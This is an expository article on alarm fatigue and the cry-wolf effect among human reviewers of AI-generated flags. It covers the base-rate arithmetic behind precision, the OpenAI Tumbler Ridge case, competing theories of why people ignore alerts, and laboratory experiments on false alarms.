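# Alarm fatigue and the cry-wolf effect when AI flags cases for human review

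## Alerts, false alarms and what a reliability estimate needs

An alert, or flag, is a signal from an automated system that a case may need human attention. Smoke detectors and heart monitors produce alerts, as do AI systems that scan conversations, benefit claims or computer networks and pass suspicious cases to a person. These systems also produce false alarms, which are alerts on cases without the problem the system looks for. After many false alarms, people tend to respond to later alerts more slowly or ignore them, including the correct ones. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and hospital staff use the broader term alarm fatigue. Both matter wherever an organisation relies on human reviewers as a safeguard, because a correct alert can prevent harm only if someone acts on it.

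In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, flagged a user's account during a scan for misuse. Human reviewers examined the account, and the company banned it but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the user killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, according to police allegations reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). That month O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not referred the account because in June 2025 it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria so that a referral no longer requires the user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today.

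Someone opened the flag, judged it and acted on it, though less strongly than hindsight calls for, so this was not a case of alarm fatigue. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports claims that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which the company denies. The province of British Columbia has also sued, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026). The detector flagged the case in both OpenAI's and the plaintiffs' accounts, which differ on whether a referral rule or a management decision kept the warning from the police.

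The response probability is the chance that a person who receives a true flag takes the right action. A single case or a count of actions taken is not enough to estimate it. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline to measure them by, as Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. To calculate a rate, one would need to know how many flagged users were really dangerous and how many of those OpenAI referred.

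### Why most flags on a rare problem are false

The base rate is the share of all cases that have the problem. The hit rate is the share of those cases that the system flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision, which researchers in medicine and human factors call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, argue that precision is what operators can learn from experience. A person who answers alarms all day gets a fair idea of how often they are right. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are properties of the system that the operator can't observe directly.

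The four quantities fit together in one formula:

precision = (base rate × hit rate) / (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose a hypothetical detector, System A, has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. If it screens 10,000 cases, of which 10 are harmful, it flags 9 of the harmful cases and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Most people would call System A a good detector, but only 9 of the about 109 flags the reviewer receives are correct, a precision of 8.3%.

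| Variant, per 10,000 cases | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, 10 harmful cases | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| Hit rate raised to 100% | 10 | 100 | 9.1% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| System A, but 100 harmful cases | 90 | 99 | 48% |

A perfect hit rate barely helps, because there is only one more harmful case to find. Cutting the false-alarm rate by a factor of ten helps greatly, as it would if harmful cases were ten times as common. The odds show why. System A is 90 times as likely to flag a harmful case as a harmless one, so a flag is strong evidence of harm. But harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so the odds that a flagged case is harmless are still 999 to 90, or about 11 to 1. For half the flags to be true, the false-alarm rate has to be about as small as the base rate.

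The rarity of harmful cases makes a flag less reliable, but it makes the absence of a flag more reliable. System A leaves about 9,890 cases unflagged, and only one of them is harmful. A reviewer who takes no precautions when there is no flag will almost always be right, and one who dismisses every flag without reading it will be right eleven times in twelve.

The same arithmetic has affected computer security staff for decades. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) traces the formal argument in that field to work by Axelsson. It also cites measurements from one large operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a true attack. That share is hundreds of times lower than System A's.

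Real flag streams can also show a jump like the one in the table. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes an educational AI product whose developers used language models as judges to flag faulty outputs for an analyst. At first the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were true, a precision of 0.6%. After the developers recalibrated them, they raised 88 flags, of which 43 were true, a precision of 48.9%. The second set included more real failures than the first, so the higher precision did not reduce detection. Five other judges, most of them meant to check whether outputs followed instructions, did not reach the precision the developers wanted. The figures also do not measure how much more often an analyst acts on flags from a stream of 88 than from a stream of 4,002.

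### What moving the threshold costs

Many detectors score each case and flag it when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more harmful cases. The hit rate in the third row of the table is still 90%, so that row describes a better detector than System A, and raising System A's threshold could not produce it.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, gives a rough estimate of how many more harmful cases a higher threshold would miss. Its simplest version assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless cases follow two bell curves of equal width. If System A fits that assumption, a threshold high enough to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% also cuts the hit rate from 90% to about 70%. The reviewer then sees 7 true flags and 10 false ones. Precision rises to 41%, but the system misses three harmful cases instead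 of one.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how often reviewers act on true flags. If they act on 70% of System A's true flags at the original threshold, they stop 6.3 harmful cases out of 10. At the stricter threshold, they would have to act on about 90% to do as well. A designer who assumes that people act on every true flag will always see the stricter threshold as less safe, but it could be safer if the cry-wolf effect is large enough that reducing false alarms raises the response rate above that level.

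*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats choosing a threshold as weighing misses against false alarms, and applies this to language models that audit other work. When these auditors also saw a detailed trace of how the work was produced, their miss rate fell from 1.4% to zero, but their false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. Per 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, so the trace is worth including only if a miss is at least fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. This ratio depends on the share of items that are flawed. At System A's base rate of one in 1,000, with the same error rates, a miss would have to be about 15,000 times as harmful for the trace to break even.

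The people who set thresholds often do not bear the consequences of both missed cases and unnecessary alerts. Developers of clinical software have been reluctant to remove alerts because they fear liability if a patient comes to harm without a warning, according to a commentary cited in PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient-safety programme. An unnecessary alert affects developers very little, because it takes up the clinician's time and attention.

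### Distrust, overload and misplaced trust

In the cry-wolf effect, as Manzey and colleagues describe it, a person learns to distrust alerts that are usually wrong and responds to later ones late or not at all. This can happen without a heavy workload. For example, an alarm that sounds once a month and is wrong eleven times in twelve could produce the effect.

Alarm fatigue is broader than the cry-wolf effect. PSNet defines alert fatigue, the term used for alarm fatigue in clinical software, as the desensitisation of busy workers to safety alerts. Its primer puts the number of alerts first among the causes and the unimportance of most of them second. An unimportant alert can be true but not actionable, such as a correct warning about a drug interaction that calls for no change to the prescription. Even a reviewer who trusts every alert can miss true ones when there are too many to read. If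 System A sends 109 flags in a day, 9 of them true, and the reviewer has time to read only 50, in no particular order, the reviewer will miss about 5 of the true ones.

Staff can also learn to distrust alerts from their colleagues. PSNet describes a hospitalised teenager who received 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic, in large part because colleagues had advised the ordering physician to "just ignore the alerts". A shared expectation among staff about when they may dismiss an alert is an override norm. It can make newcomers less likely to respond to alerts even before they have seen a false alarm.

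Automation bias is the opposite problem, in which people accept a system's output when they should not. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, describes a randomised study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help while the researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%, and even in the last block they did not reliably override the AI. Only 12.5% volunteered that it had got worse. A commonly proposed remedy is to have people form a view before seeing the AI's answer, but the group that had to do this did worse than the others in the final block, at 52% against 65%. The percentages will not carry over to other work, because this was a laboratory task on one skill, 38% of participants were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most real systems do. Banks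 worry about a milder form of the same problem, which Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, calls automation complacency, where inattentive staff miss the errors of a model that is right most of the time.

A person can both distrust a system and trust it too much. Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting as an alert suggests, from reliance, which is taking no precaution when the system raises no alert. A reviewer of System A might reasonably doubt its flags and rely heavily on the absence of a flag, and would then miss harmful cases among both the flagged and the unflagged. Reducing false alarms may reduce distrust but increase excessive trust, because users get less practice at disagreeing with the system.

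### Interruptions, queues and approval prompts

Some alerts interrupt the user's work, such as a warning that opens while a doctor is writing a prescription and must be dealt with before the doctor can go on. Users respond to nearly every such alert, but often by overriding it, which means dismissing it or proceeding against it. Because an interruption takes attention even when the alert is unimportant, one of PSNet's suggestions is that only severe alerts should interrupt.

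Other flags wait in a queue. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that pass accounts and conversations to trained staff, who review the context and may find a violation, escalate the case, or dismiss or deprioritise it as low risk. A queue can fail because no one decides what to do with a flag. The security survey measures this with the uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which no one has reached a verdict. A reviewer who reaches a true flag after the harm has happened has also failed to respond usefully.

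An approval prompt halts work until a person says yes or no. For example, an AI agent that writes software may ask before it deletes a file or runs a command. The type of action often triggers these prompts, without any suspicion that something is wrong. If the agent asks about every action, it flags all the harmful and harmless ones alike, and precision drops to the base rate. If 10 in 10,000 actions are harmful, the right answer is yes 999 times in 1,000. The typical failure is actively approving a harmful action, and clicking approve is also the fastest way to get back to work.

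### Putting a number on the reviewer

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and other hazardous installations have long quantified human failure. In human reliability analysis, the analyst defines a task, such as closing a certain valve within ten minutes of an alarm, and assigns it a human error probability, which is the chance that a person fails at the task when the need arises. The analyst then adjusts this probability for performance-shaping factors such as workload, time pressure, training and display design. If the starting probability is 1 in 100 and the analyst judges that heavy workload makes failure five times as likely, the estimate becomes 5 in 100 and the response probability 95%. The industrial rules for alarms developed around estimates of this sort. For AI flags, the obvious candidates for performance-shaping factors are precision, alert load and override norms.

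A single reliability figure also averages over reviewers who may differ greatly. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports research in which people's scores on face-recognition tests varied widely, and face-recognition algorithms agreed most with the highest scorers. One reviewer could therefore misjudge a flagged match that another would judge correctly.

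The share of errors corrected through alerts is the hit rate multiplied by the response probability. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) varies the two separately in a simulation of the US food-aid programme, where an AI flags payment errors and staff correct them. If the AI flags 80% of detectable errors and staff correct 80% of those, 64% are corrected through flags. In a combined scheme, staff also give cases without a flag an ordinary review. Under that scheme, 25 jurisdictions could still reach the target with lower detection, and 24 could with lower human success. Ordinary review can find an error that the AI missed, but a flagged case gets no second review, so its error remains if the reviewer mishandles the flag.

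Precision in these runs stays at 80%, nearly ten times System A's. When the simulated AI detects more errors, it also sends staff more false flags. The runs assume that staff remain just as successful at correcting the real errors it flags, an assumption the cry-wolf effect puts in doubt.

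## Theories of why people stop responding to alerts

Whether staff keep catching real errors as false flags increase depends on why people stop responding to alerts. They may decide that responding is not worthwhile, learn to distrust the system, stop noticing alerts or expecting to find errors, or run out of time. More than one reason can apply to the same reviewer, but they need different remedies. For example, hiring a second reviewer helps with a shortage of time but doesn't give anyone a reason to trust the alerts.

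### Rational choice

Let p be the precision of an alert, B the benefit of acting on a true one and C the cost of acting on a false one. On average, acting gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × C, so it pays when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C)

If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a needless response, the threshold for acting on a flag is a 1/51 chance that it is correct, or about 2%. System A, the hypothetical detector, has a precision of 8.3%, well above that threshold. Acting on all 109 of its flags prevents 9 × 50 = 450 units of harm and causes 100. A reviewer who ignores System A because it is wrong eleven times in twelve is making a serious mistake, at least from the organisation's point of view.

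Meteorologists use the same reasoning to decide when to issue a warning. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, write the threshold as C/L, where L is the loss if nobody responds to a real danger and C is the cost of responding, whether or not the danger is real. A correct response then saves L − C, and substituting this for B gives the same threshold. In their version of Aesop's fable, answering the boy's cry costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 at $10 an hour, and a wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. The threshold is therefore 10%, so the villagers, who gave up after two or three false alarms, should have kept responding even if nine cries in ten were false.

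The formula gives different answers for people with different stakes. Suppose a miss does the organisation 50 units of harm, but managers rarely trace a miss back to a named reviewer, so catching a true case is worth only 5 units to the reviewer personally. A needless check takes the reviewer 1 unit of effort. The reviewer's threshold is then 1/6, or about 17%, and System A falls well short of it. The reviewer does best to ignore every flag, although the organisation wants every flag answered. System A's flags would be worth checking only if the reviewer's stake exceeded about 11 units, more than a fifth of the organisation's. Clinical software developers who keep unnecessary alerts for fear of liability have the opposite incentive.

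Manzey and colleagues point out that strictly rational people would respond to all alerts of a given kind or to none, depending on whether precision is above their threshold. In experiments, individuals more often respond to a share of alerts that roughly matches the precision, which is called probability matching. A gradual decline in a whole team's response rate is weaker evidence against rational choice, because members could have different thresholds and each stop abruptly when precision falls below their own.

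People can often check an alert before they decide whether to act on it. Manzey and colleagues expected people to check most often at a precision of 50%, where they are least sure whether an alert is true. Cost-benefit reasoning instead predicts the most checking where acting on an alert and ignoring it have about the same expected value, because a check is most useful there. This happens at a precision of C/(B + C), where C is the harm done by a needless response and B is the harm prevented by responding to a true alert. If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a needless response, the peak is at a precision of about 2%, where a person can be almost certain that any given alert is false.

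Roulston and Smith also ask what a forecaster should do if the public does not follow the formula. In their model, the chance that people comply is the warning threshold raised to the power λ, where λ is the strength of the cry-wolf effect. When λ is zero, everyone complies with every warning. As λ grows, people comply only when forecasters reserve warnings for near-certain events. With λ at 1, a negligible cost of responding, and all forecast probabilities equally common, the best policy is to warn only when the probability of the event is above 58%, though the standard formula would put the threshold near zero.

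In this model, raising the threshold helps most when people are only mildly intolerant of false alarms. With a cost–loss ratio of 1%, it can then cut expected costs by more than half. The saving is below 5% when people are very intolerant and confident forecasts are rare, because people respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can hardly ever issue. This is discouraging for detectors of rare harms, whose scores seldom justify much confidence. But Roulston and Smith chose the compliance curve for simplicity and say the real relationship is poorly understood.

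### Learned distrust

*Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984) gave the fullest early account of how false alarms destroy credibility. Breznitz argued that a false alarm is itself a threat, because people remember it and are less prepared for the next real danger. He studied how the effect varies with the probability of the threat and the pacing of warnings, and whether explaining the cause of a false alarm restores credibility.

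The evacuation siren in Carnation, Washington, has given many false alarms. One resident told Nautilus that she would now wait and try to find out whether an alarm was real, though she recognised that waiting was probably the wrong decision. She still notices the siren and feels a rush of panic when it sounds, but she no longer believes it.

Rational people also trust a system less when it is often wrong, so the two explanations overlap. They differ in how far trust falls and what can restore it. In the fable, a villager who started with no idea of the boy's reliability would still put the chance of a wolf at 20% after three false cries, according to Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a short record. That is twice the threshold, so a villager who stays home distrusts the boy more than the evidence supports.

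Luck also affects how much reviewers trust a system. The first ten flags from System A will all be false about 42% of the time, so two reviewers of the same system can form quite different opinions of it in their first week. A reviewer who then stops opening flags also stops finding out which ones are true. If developers later improve the detector, that reviewer will not notice and may keep distrusting it, whereas a reviewer who followed the formula and knew the new precision would change behaviour at once.

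If people ignore alerts because they no longer find them credible, explaining false alarms should help. In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note on public warnings, Mackie (2023) reports that people who understand why a single false alarm happened usually respond to the next warning as readily as before. But when a high share of warnings about a hazard are false alarms, Mackie reports that the warnings become less effective over time at prompting early action, although information after the event can make people more willing to tolerate false alarms.

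In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguished compliance, which is trust in an alert, from reliance, which is trust in the absence of one. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that a rational person's compliance should depend only on precision, and their reliance only on the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged cases that are harmless. For System A, that value is 99.99%. Knowing how often the system is right about unflagged cases doesn't help someone judge a flagged one.

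Compliance with alerts and reliance on their absence do not seem to be fully independent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms reduced both, while misses reduced only reliance. Wiczorek and colleagues found a similar asymmetry. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people may form one overall impression of a system, which false alarms damage more because they are easier to notice than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues doubt that noticeability alone explains the asymmetry, because false alarms still affected reliance in their experiment when participants received feedback on every error of either kind. They suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so any loss of trust makes them reluctant to relax when there is no alert.

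If false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance, people using a detector with many false alarms will keep checking cases themselves between alerts. This wastes their attention if the detector misses almost nothing. If it misses many cases, the extra checking may catch some of them, and removing the false alarms may take away that protection.

### Habituation and low expectations

Habituation is the decline in response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence, as when people who live beside a railway stop hearing the trains. It can happen whatever a person believes about the alert, so a doctor who thinks a warning box is usually right may still close it unread the hundredth time it appears. If habituation is the problem, true alerts that call for no action should reduce attention as much as false ones do, and a new sound or layout should restore some of the response even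 if the system is no more accurate.

Low expectations take effect later, when a person is already examining a case. In visual search, where people look for a target among other items, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues, who first demonstrated it in 2005, cut the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the effect with baggage scans, mammograms and driving hazards. In data from a mobile game that simulates airport screening, players found 92% of items that appeared in more than 1% of searches but only 27% of those in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items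 Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

For a reviewer who reads only flagged cases, the prevalence of real problems equals the precision of the flags. System A raises it from 0.1% among all cases to 8.3% among flagged ones. That should make the reviewer more alert to real problems than someone who reads unfiltered cases, but less alert than someone who reads cases of which half are real problems. Prevalence doesn't rise for someone who answers an approval prompt for every action, because the prompts aren't filtered.

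People might miss rare targets because they find them harder to distinguish from other items or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these explanations. When targets were rare, people shifted towards answering "absent" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their ability to distinguish targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be inflated. The shift did not reliably differ between novices and professionals.

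Some of this shift is sensible, because weak signs of a target are more likely to be misleading when targets are rare. The decision threshold determines how much evidence a reviewer should require after opening a flag. The odds that a System A flag is false are about 11 to 1, and a miss is 50 times as bad for the organisation as a needless response. Dividing 11 by 50 gives about 0.2, so a reviewer who shares the organisation's priorities should act unless the contents of the case are at least five times as likely for a harmless case as for a harmful one. The reviewer for whom a miss is only 5 times as bad as a needless response would instead want contents about twice as likely for a harmful case. Both reviewers are consistent, but they would decide many borderline cases differently.

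Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect in studies that told people after each trial whether they were right, probably because most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. They also discuss experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people widened it to include items they would previously have left out. A reviewer who never learns whether a dismissal was correct might therefore become more suspicious over time. At the least, laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the low-prevalence effect for such reviewers.

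A newer explanation is that people searching for rare targets stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to search for a coloured letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 1,420 trials for one group and in half of them for the other. After a quarter of the trials, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about something other than the search. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. Participants received no feedback on their answers, which may be the condition in which lapses of attention matter most and a shift towards answering "absent" matters least. The researchers also measured mind wandering by self-report and did not control it, so the causal claim is less secure.

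The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If reviewers demand too much evidence, raising the share of true cases or changing the consequences of errors should help. If their minds wander, shorter shifts or more varied work might help as much, even if the flags stay the same.

### Overload

People who trust an alert system and pay attention to it can still fail to respond when they are overloaded. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, identifies a demanding main task as a cause of missed responses, separate from unreliable alarms. A nurse who is resuscitating one patient cannot answer another patient's monitor, however accurate it is.

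Flags in a queue can face long delays even when their number is within what a reviewer can handle. Suppose a reviewer can judge 50 a day on average. If flags arrive at random times and some take longer than others, the simplest queueing model gives the average time from arrival to decision, in working days, as 1/(50 − arrivals per day). That is a tenth of a day at 40 flags a day and a full day at 49, so a rise of less than a quarter in the load makes the delay ten times as long. Above 50, the backlog keeps growing. Precision doesn't affect these delays, which would be the same if every flag were true.

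Load can also change what people choose to do. Checking a flag takes more time away from other work when the load is heavy, which raises C and therefore the threshold C/(B + C). A reviewer may sensibly skip flags on a busy day that would deserve a response on a quiet one. Manzey and colleagues expected that extra tasks would make people check fewer alerts and rely instead on their general opinion of the system, following its alerts more often when precision was above 50% and ignoring them more often when it was below. If so, a heavy load could lead people who only mildly distrust a system to ignore its alerts altogether.

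### Telling the explanations apart

Improving a detector doesn't usually show which explanation is right, because precision and load tend to change together. Cutting System A's false-alarm rate to 0.1%, for example, raises precision to 47% but also reduces the load from 109 flags to 19. If reviewers then respond to more of the true flags, they may trust the system more or just have more time. Experiments can have the same problem. In the study by Dixon and colleagues, people whose aid gave false alarms received 72 alerts in 80 trials, while those with a perfect aid received 40. The researchers acknowledge that the extra interruptions might explain part of their results, and suggest equalising the number of alerts.

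An organisation could change the load alone by dividing System A's flags at random between two reviewers. Each would receive about 55 flags at the same precision of 8.3%. To change precision alone, it could use the better detector to screen nearly six times as many cases, which would again produce about 109 flags, 47% of them true. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Higher precision, same load | Lower load, same precision |
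|---|---|---|
| Rational choice | Each reviewer starts responding once precision passes a personal threshold | Little change, unless reviewing takes time from valuable work |
| Learned distrust | Responses recover gradually as reviewers see more true flags | Little change |
| Habituation | Little change | Reviewers notice more of the alerts |
| Low expectations | Reviewers recognise more of the true cases they read | Little change |
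| Overload | No change | Reviewers reach more true flags in time |

Rational choice and learned distrust are the hardest theories to tell apart because both predict more responses when precision rises. Telling reviewers that the detector has improved should change a rational reviewer's behaviour immediately, while a distrustful reviewer will want to see it work first. Making reviewers answerable for the cases they miss should also raise the response rate if they were ignoring flags because they had no personal stake.

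Records of how reviewers handle each flag would also help identify the cause. If reviewers leave true flags unopened when they have time to spare, distrust or weak incentives are likely causes. If unopened flags pile up only on busy days, overload is more likely. If a reviewer opens and reads a true flag but dismisses it, that suggests low expectations, wandering attention or a difficult case.

These causes can also combine. A reviewer who has time to read only 50 of System A's 109 flags, and correctly judges 70% of the true flags among them, will act on about 32% of all true flags. Hiring enough staff to read every flag would raise that to 70%, if accuracy stayed the same. Perfect judgement without more staff would raise it only to 46%.

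## Laboratory experiments on false alarms

In a laboratory, researchers can set the precision of an alarm system and count how many alarms people answer. Most participants have been students who respond to a simulated alarm system while doing a second task.

### Slower answers and probability matching

In *System operator response to warnings of danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) varied the share of warnings that were true and timed people's responses. According to Manzey and colleagues, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of the warnings were true, but slowly when only 25% were.

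Bliss tested whether people respond to alarms at all, using 138 students who alternated between two main tasks while alarms sounded. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, and about 10% answered either all alarms or none. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton reported the same pattern in a 1995 article. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also modestly changed response rates.

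Probability matching, or answering the same share of alarms as are true, is a poor way to maximize correct decisions when people can't tell true alarms from false ones. At a precision of 75%, someone who answers 75% of alarms makes the correct decision 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), while someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time. At a precision of 25%, a matcher is also right less often than someone who ignores every alarm. But the matcher still catches a quarter of the flagged problems, while someone who ignores every alarm catches none, so matching does less damage if misses are serious enough.

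If reviewers matched their response rate to a detector's reliability, their probability of responding to a flag would equal the detector's precision. Reviewers of System A, the hypothetical detector whose flags are 8.3% true, would act on 8.3% of its true flags. Later experiments suggest that this is too simple, because response rates also depend heavily on the individual and on whether people can check an alarm before answering it.

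### Alarms that nobody can check

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants, who checked product quality in a simulated chemical plant. Containers passed a checkpoint one at a time. An alarm system showed a green light if it classed the container as sound and a red light, the alarm, if it classed it as faulty. Participants had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass. Meanwhile, they did mental arithmetic to order chemicals.

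In all five groups, the alarm system flagged 80% of the faulty containers and 40% of the sound ones. The researchers changed only the share of containers that were faulty, from 5% to 81%, which gave the groups precisions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Participants practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw a table of the system's actual record, so they did not have to guess its precision.

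In this design, alert load cannot explain the weak responses at low precision, because participants had the fewest alarms to handle when precision was lowest. The system's hit rate and false-alarm rate imply about 42 alarms per 100 containers at a precision of 0.1 and about 72 at 0.9.

In one experiment, 56 participants had no way to check an alarm. By their second block of 100 containers, those in the 0.1 group answered only about 16% of alarms, while those in the 0.7 and 0.9 groups answered nearly all of them. The response rate rose most sharply between the 0.5 and 0.7 groups. Since participants could not tell true alarms from false ones, they presumably answered both at about the same rate. With a hit rate of 80%, a response rate of 16% means the system and the participants together caught about 13% of the faulty containers.

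Of the 35 people in the groups at 0.5 and below, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 answered some of them and 3 answered them all. The average response rates in these groups look like probability matching, but many individuals did something else. In the 0.1 group, the one person who answered every alarm accounted for about half of the responses from all 12 members. The response to a true alarm therefore depended mostly on who received it, which a manager could not tell from the group's average alone.

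These results conflict with Bliss's experiment, in which 90% of participants were matchers. Manzey tested more extreme precisions, but that explains only part of the difference, because about half of the participants in the 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 groups also answered nearly all alarms or nearly none. Knowing the exact precision may have helped them settle on one policy.

Experience may also push people towards a fixed policy. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang (2023) gave 41 students an aid that warned of threats in photographs with a precision of 70%, which the students had to discover for themselves. Over 100 trials, the average rate at which they followed an alarm without checking it rose from 29% to 54%. By the last quarter, 31 of the 41 followed alarms without checking either more than 90% or less than 10% of the time, up from 23 in the first quarter. Students at the low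 end may still have heeded the alarms, because they could look at the photographs before deciding.

The scoring in Manzey's experiment made it sensible to ignore alarms at low precision. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so the decision threshold, C/(B + C), was 0.5. At a precision of 0.1, someone who ignored all 42 alarms gained about 68 points, and someone who answered them all lost about 68. Ignoring alarms also left more time for arithmetic, which earned points too. At a precision of exactly 0.5, answering and ignoring scored the same on the alarm task, so the people who ignored nearly every alarm lost no points on that task by doing so.

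The experiment therefore shows that people respond less to imprecise alarms when responding earns fewer points than ignoring them. It can't show what people would do if a miss were 50 times as harmful as a needless response, in which case responding would be worthwhile once about 2% of alarms were true. The participants who kept answering some alarms at precisions of 0.1 and 0.3 were giving up points. Manzey and colleagues suggest that they were reluctant to ignore an alarm. For dangerous work in which nobody can check an alarm, the researchers recommend requiring a response to every one, as is usual for collision-avoidance alarms in airliners.

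### What changes when people can check

Manzey and colleagues then gave 80 new participants the option of checking an alarm before answering it. A check took about eight seconds, kept the participant away from the arithmetic and always revealed whether the alarm was false. Having this option nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect. In the 0.1 group, people checked almost every alarm, although about nine checks in ten showed that nothing was wrong. Participants ignored fewer alarms in the second block than in the first, so repeated false alarms did not make them less responsive over the roughly 26 minutes of the main task.

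At a precision of 0.1, participants made the correct decision on 98% of alarms. Even if all their errors were missed true alarms, they acted on about 80% of the true ones, five times the rate among people who could not check. The groups with more precise alarms made more mistakes because they more often followed an alarm without checking it. At a precision of 0.7, 82% of decisions were correct.

Checking fell substantially only at a precision of 0.9, although the researchers had expected it to fall at both extremes. Participants would accept a 10% risk of reworking a sound container but not a 10% risk of passing a faulty one, even though the scoring penalised both errors equally. They may have applied their own ideas about what matters in a chemical plant, or felt that it is worse to be wrong after ignoring an alarm than after following one.

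To see whether more effort would discourage checking, the researchers made 60 other participants inspect both temperature and pressure, which took about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less overall, but the pattern across precisions stayed the same. A further 60 had the original eight-second check but also had to exchange coolant between tanks, a task that took at least 40 seconds per cycle. This extra work brought back part of the cry-wolf effect, as the groups at a precision of 0.1 show:

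| Condition | Participants in all five groups | Response at a precision of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No check possible | 56 | Answered about 16% of alarms in the second block |
| Eight-second check | 80 | Checked almost every alarm |
| Fourteen-second check | 60 | Mostly checked; 1 person in 12 ignored over 80% |
| Eight-second check and a third task | 60 | Ignored most alarms; 3 people in 12 ignored over 90% |

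The busier participants still checked most often when precision was 0.3 or 0.5, but at 0.7 they usually followed the alarm without checking. The heavier workload also made them dismiss alarms at the lowest precision and check fewer green lights. When the share of correct green lights fell from 98% to 93%, participants with two tasks went from checking almost none to checking about 40%, while those with three tasks checked only about 9%.

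Alerts can also take up too much time, even when they are all true. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, had 114 people monitor 24 changing numbers from four simulated drones with help from a voice assistant. One version of the assistant named every problem in full until its speaking time ran out. The other gave shorter alerts about problems that the listener already expected from a briefing, which left time to report more problems. People detected more problems with the shorter alerts, and detected them sooner. Neither version gave false alarms, so distrust caused by false alarms can't explain the difference.

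### When a check is worth its cost

Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, describes a rule by Yang for choosing between following, ignoring and checking an alert. It extends the decision threshold by adding k, the cost of a check that always reveals the truth. As before, B is the benefit of acting on a true alert and C is the cost of acting on a false one. Compared with ignoring the alert, the average gains are:

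acting without a check: p × B − (1 − p) × C

checking first: p × B − k

Checking is better than ignoring when precision, p, is above k/B, and better than acting at once when p is below 1 − k/C. Suppose that, for an organisation using System A, B is 50, C is 1 and the cost of a check, k, is 0.5. Checking is then the best choice at any precision between 1% and 50%, which includes System A's 8.3%.

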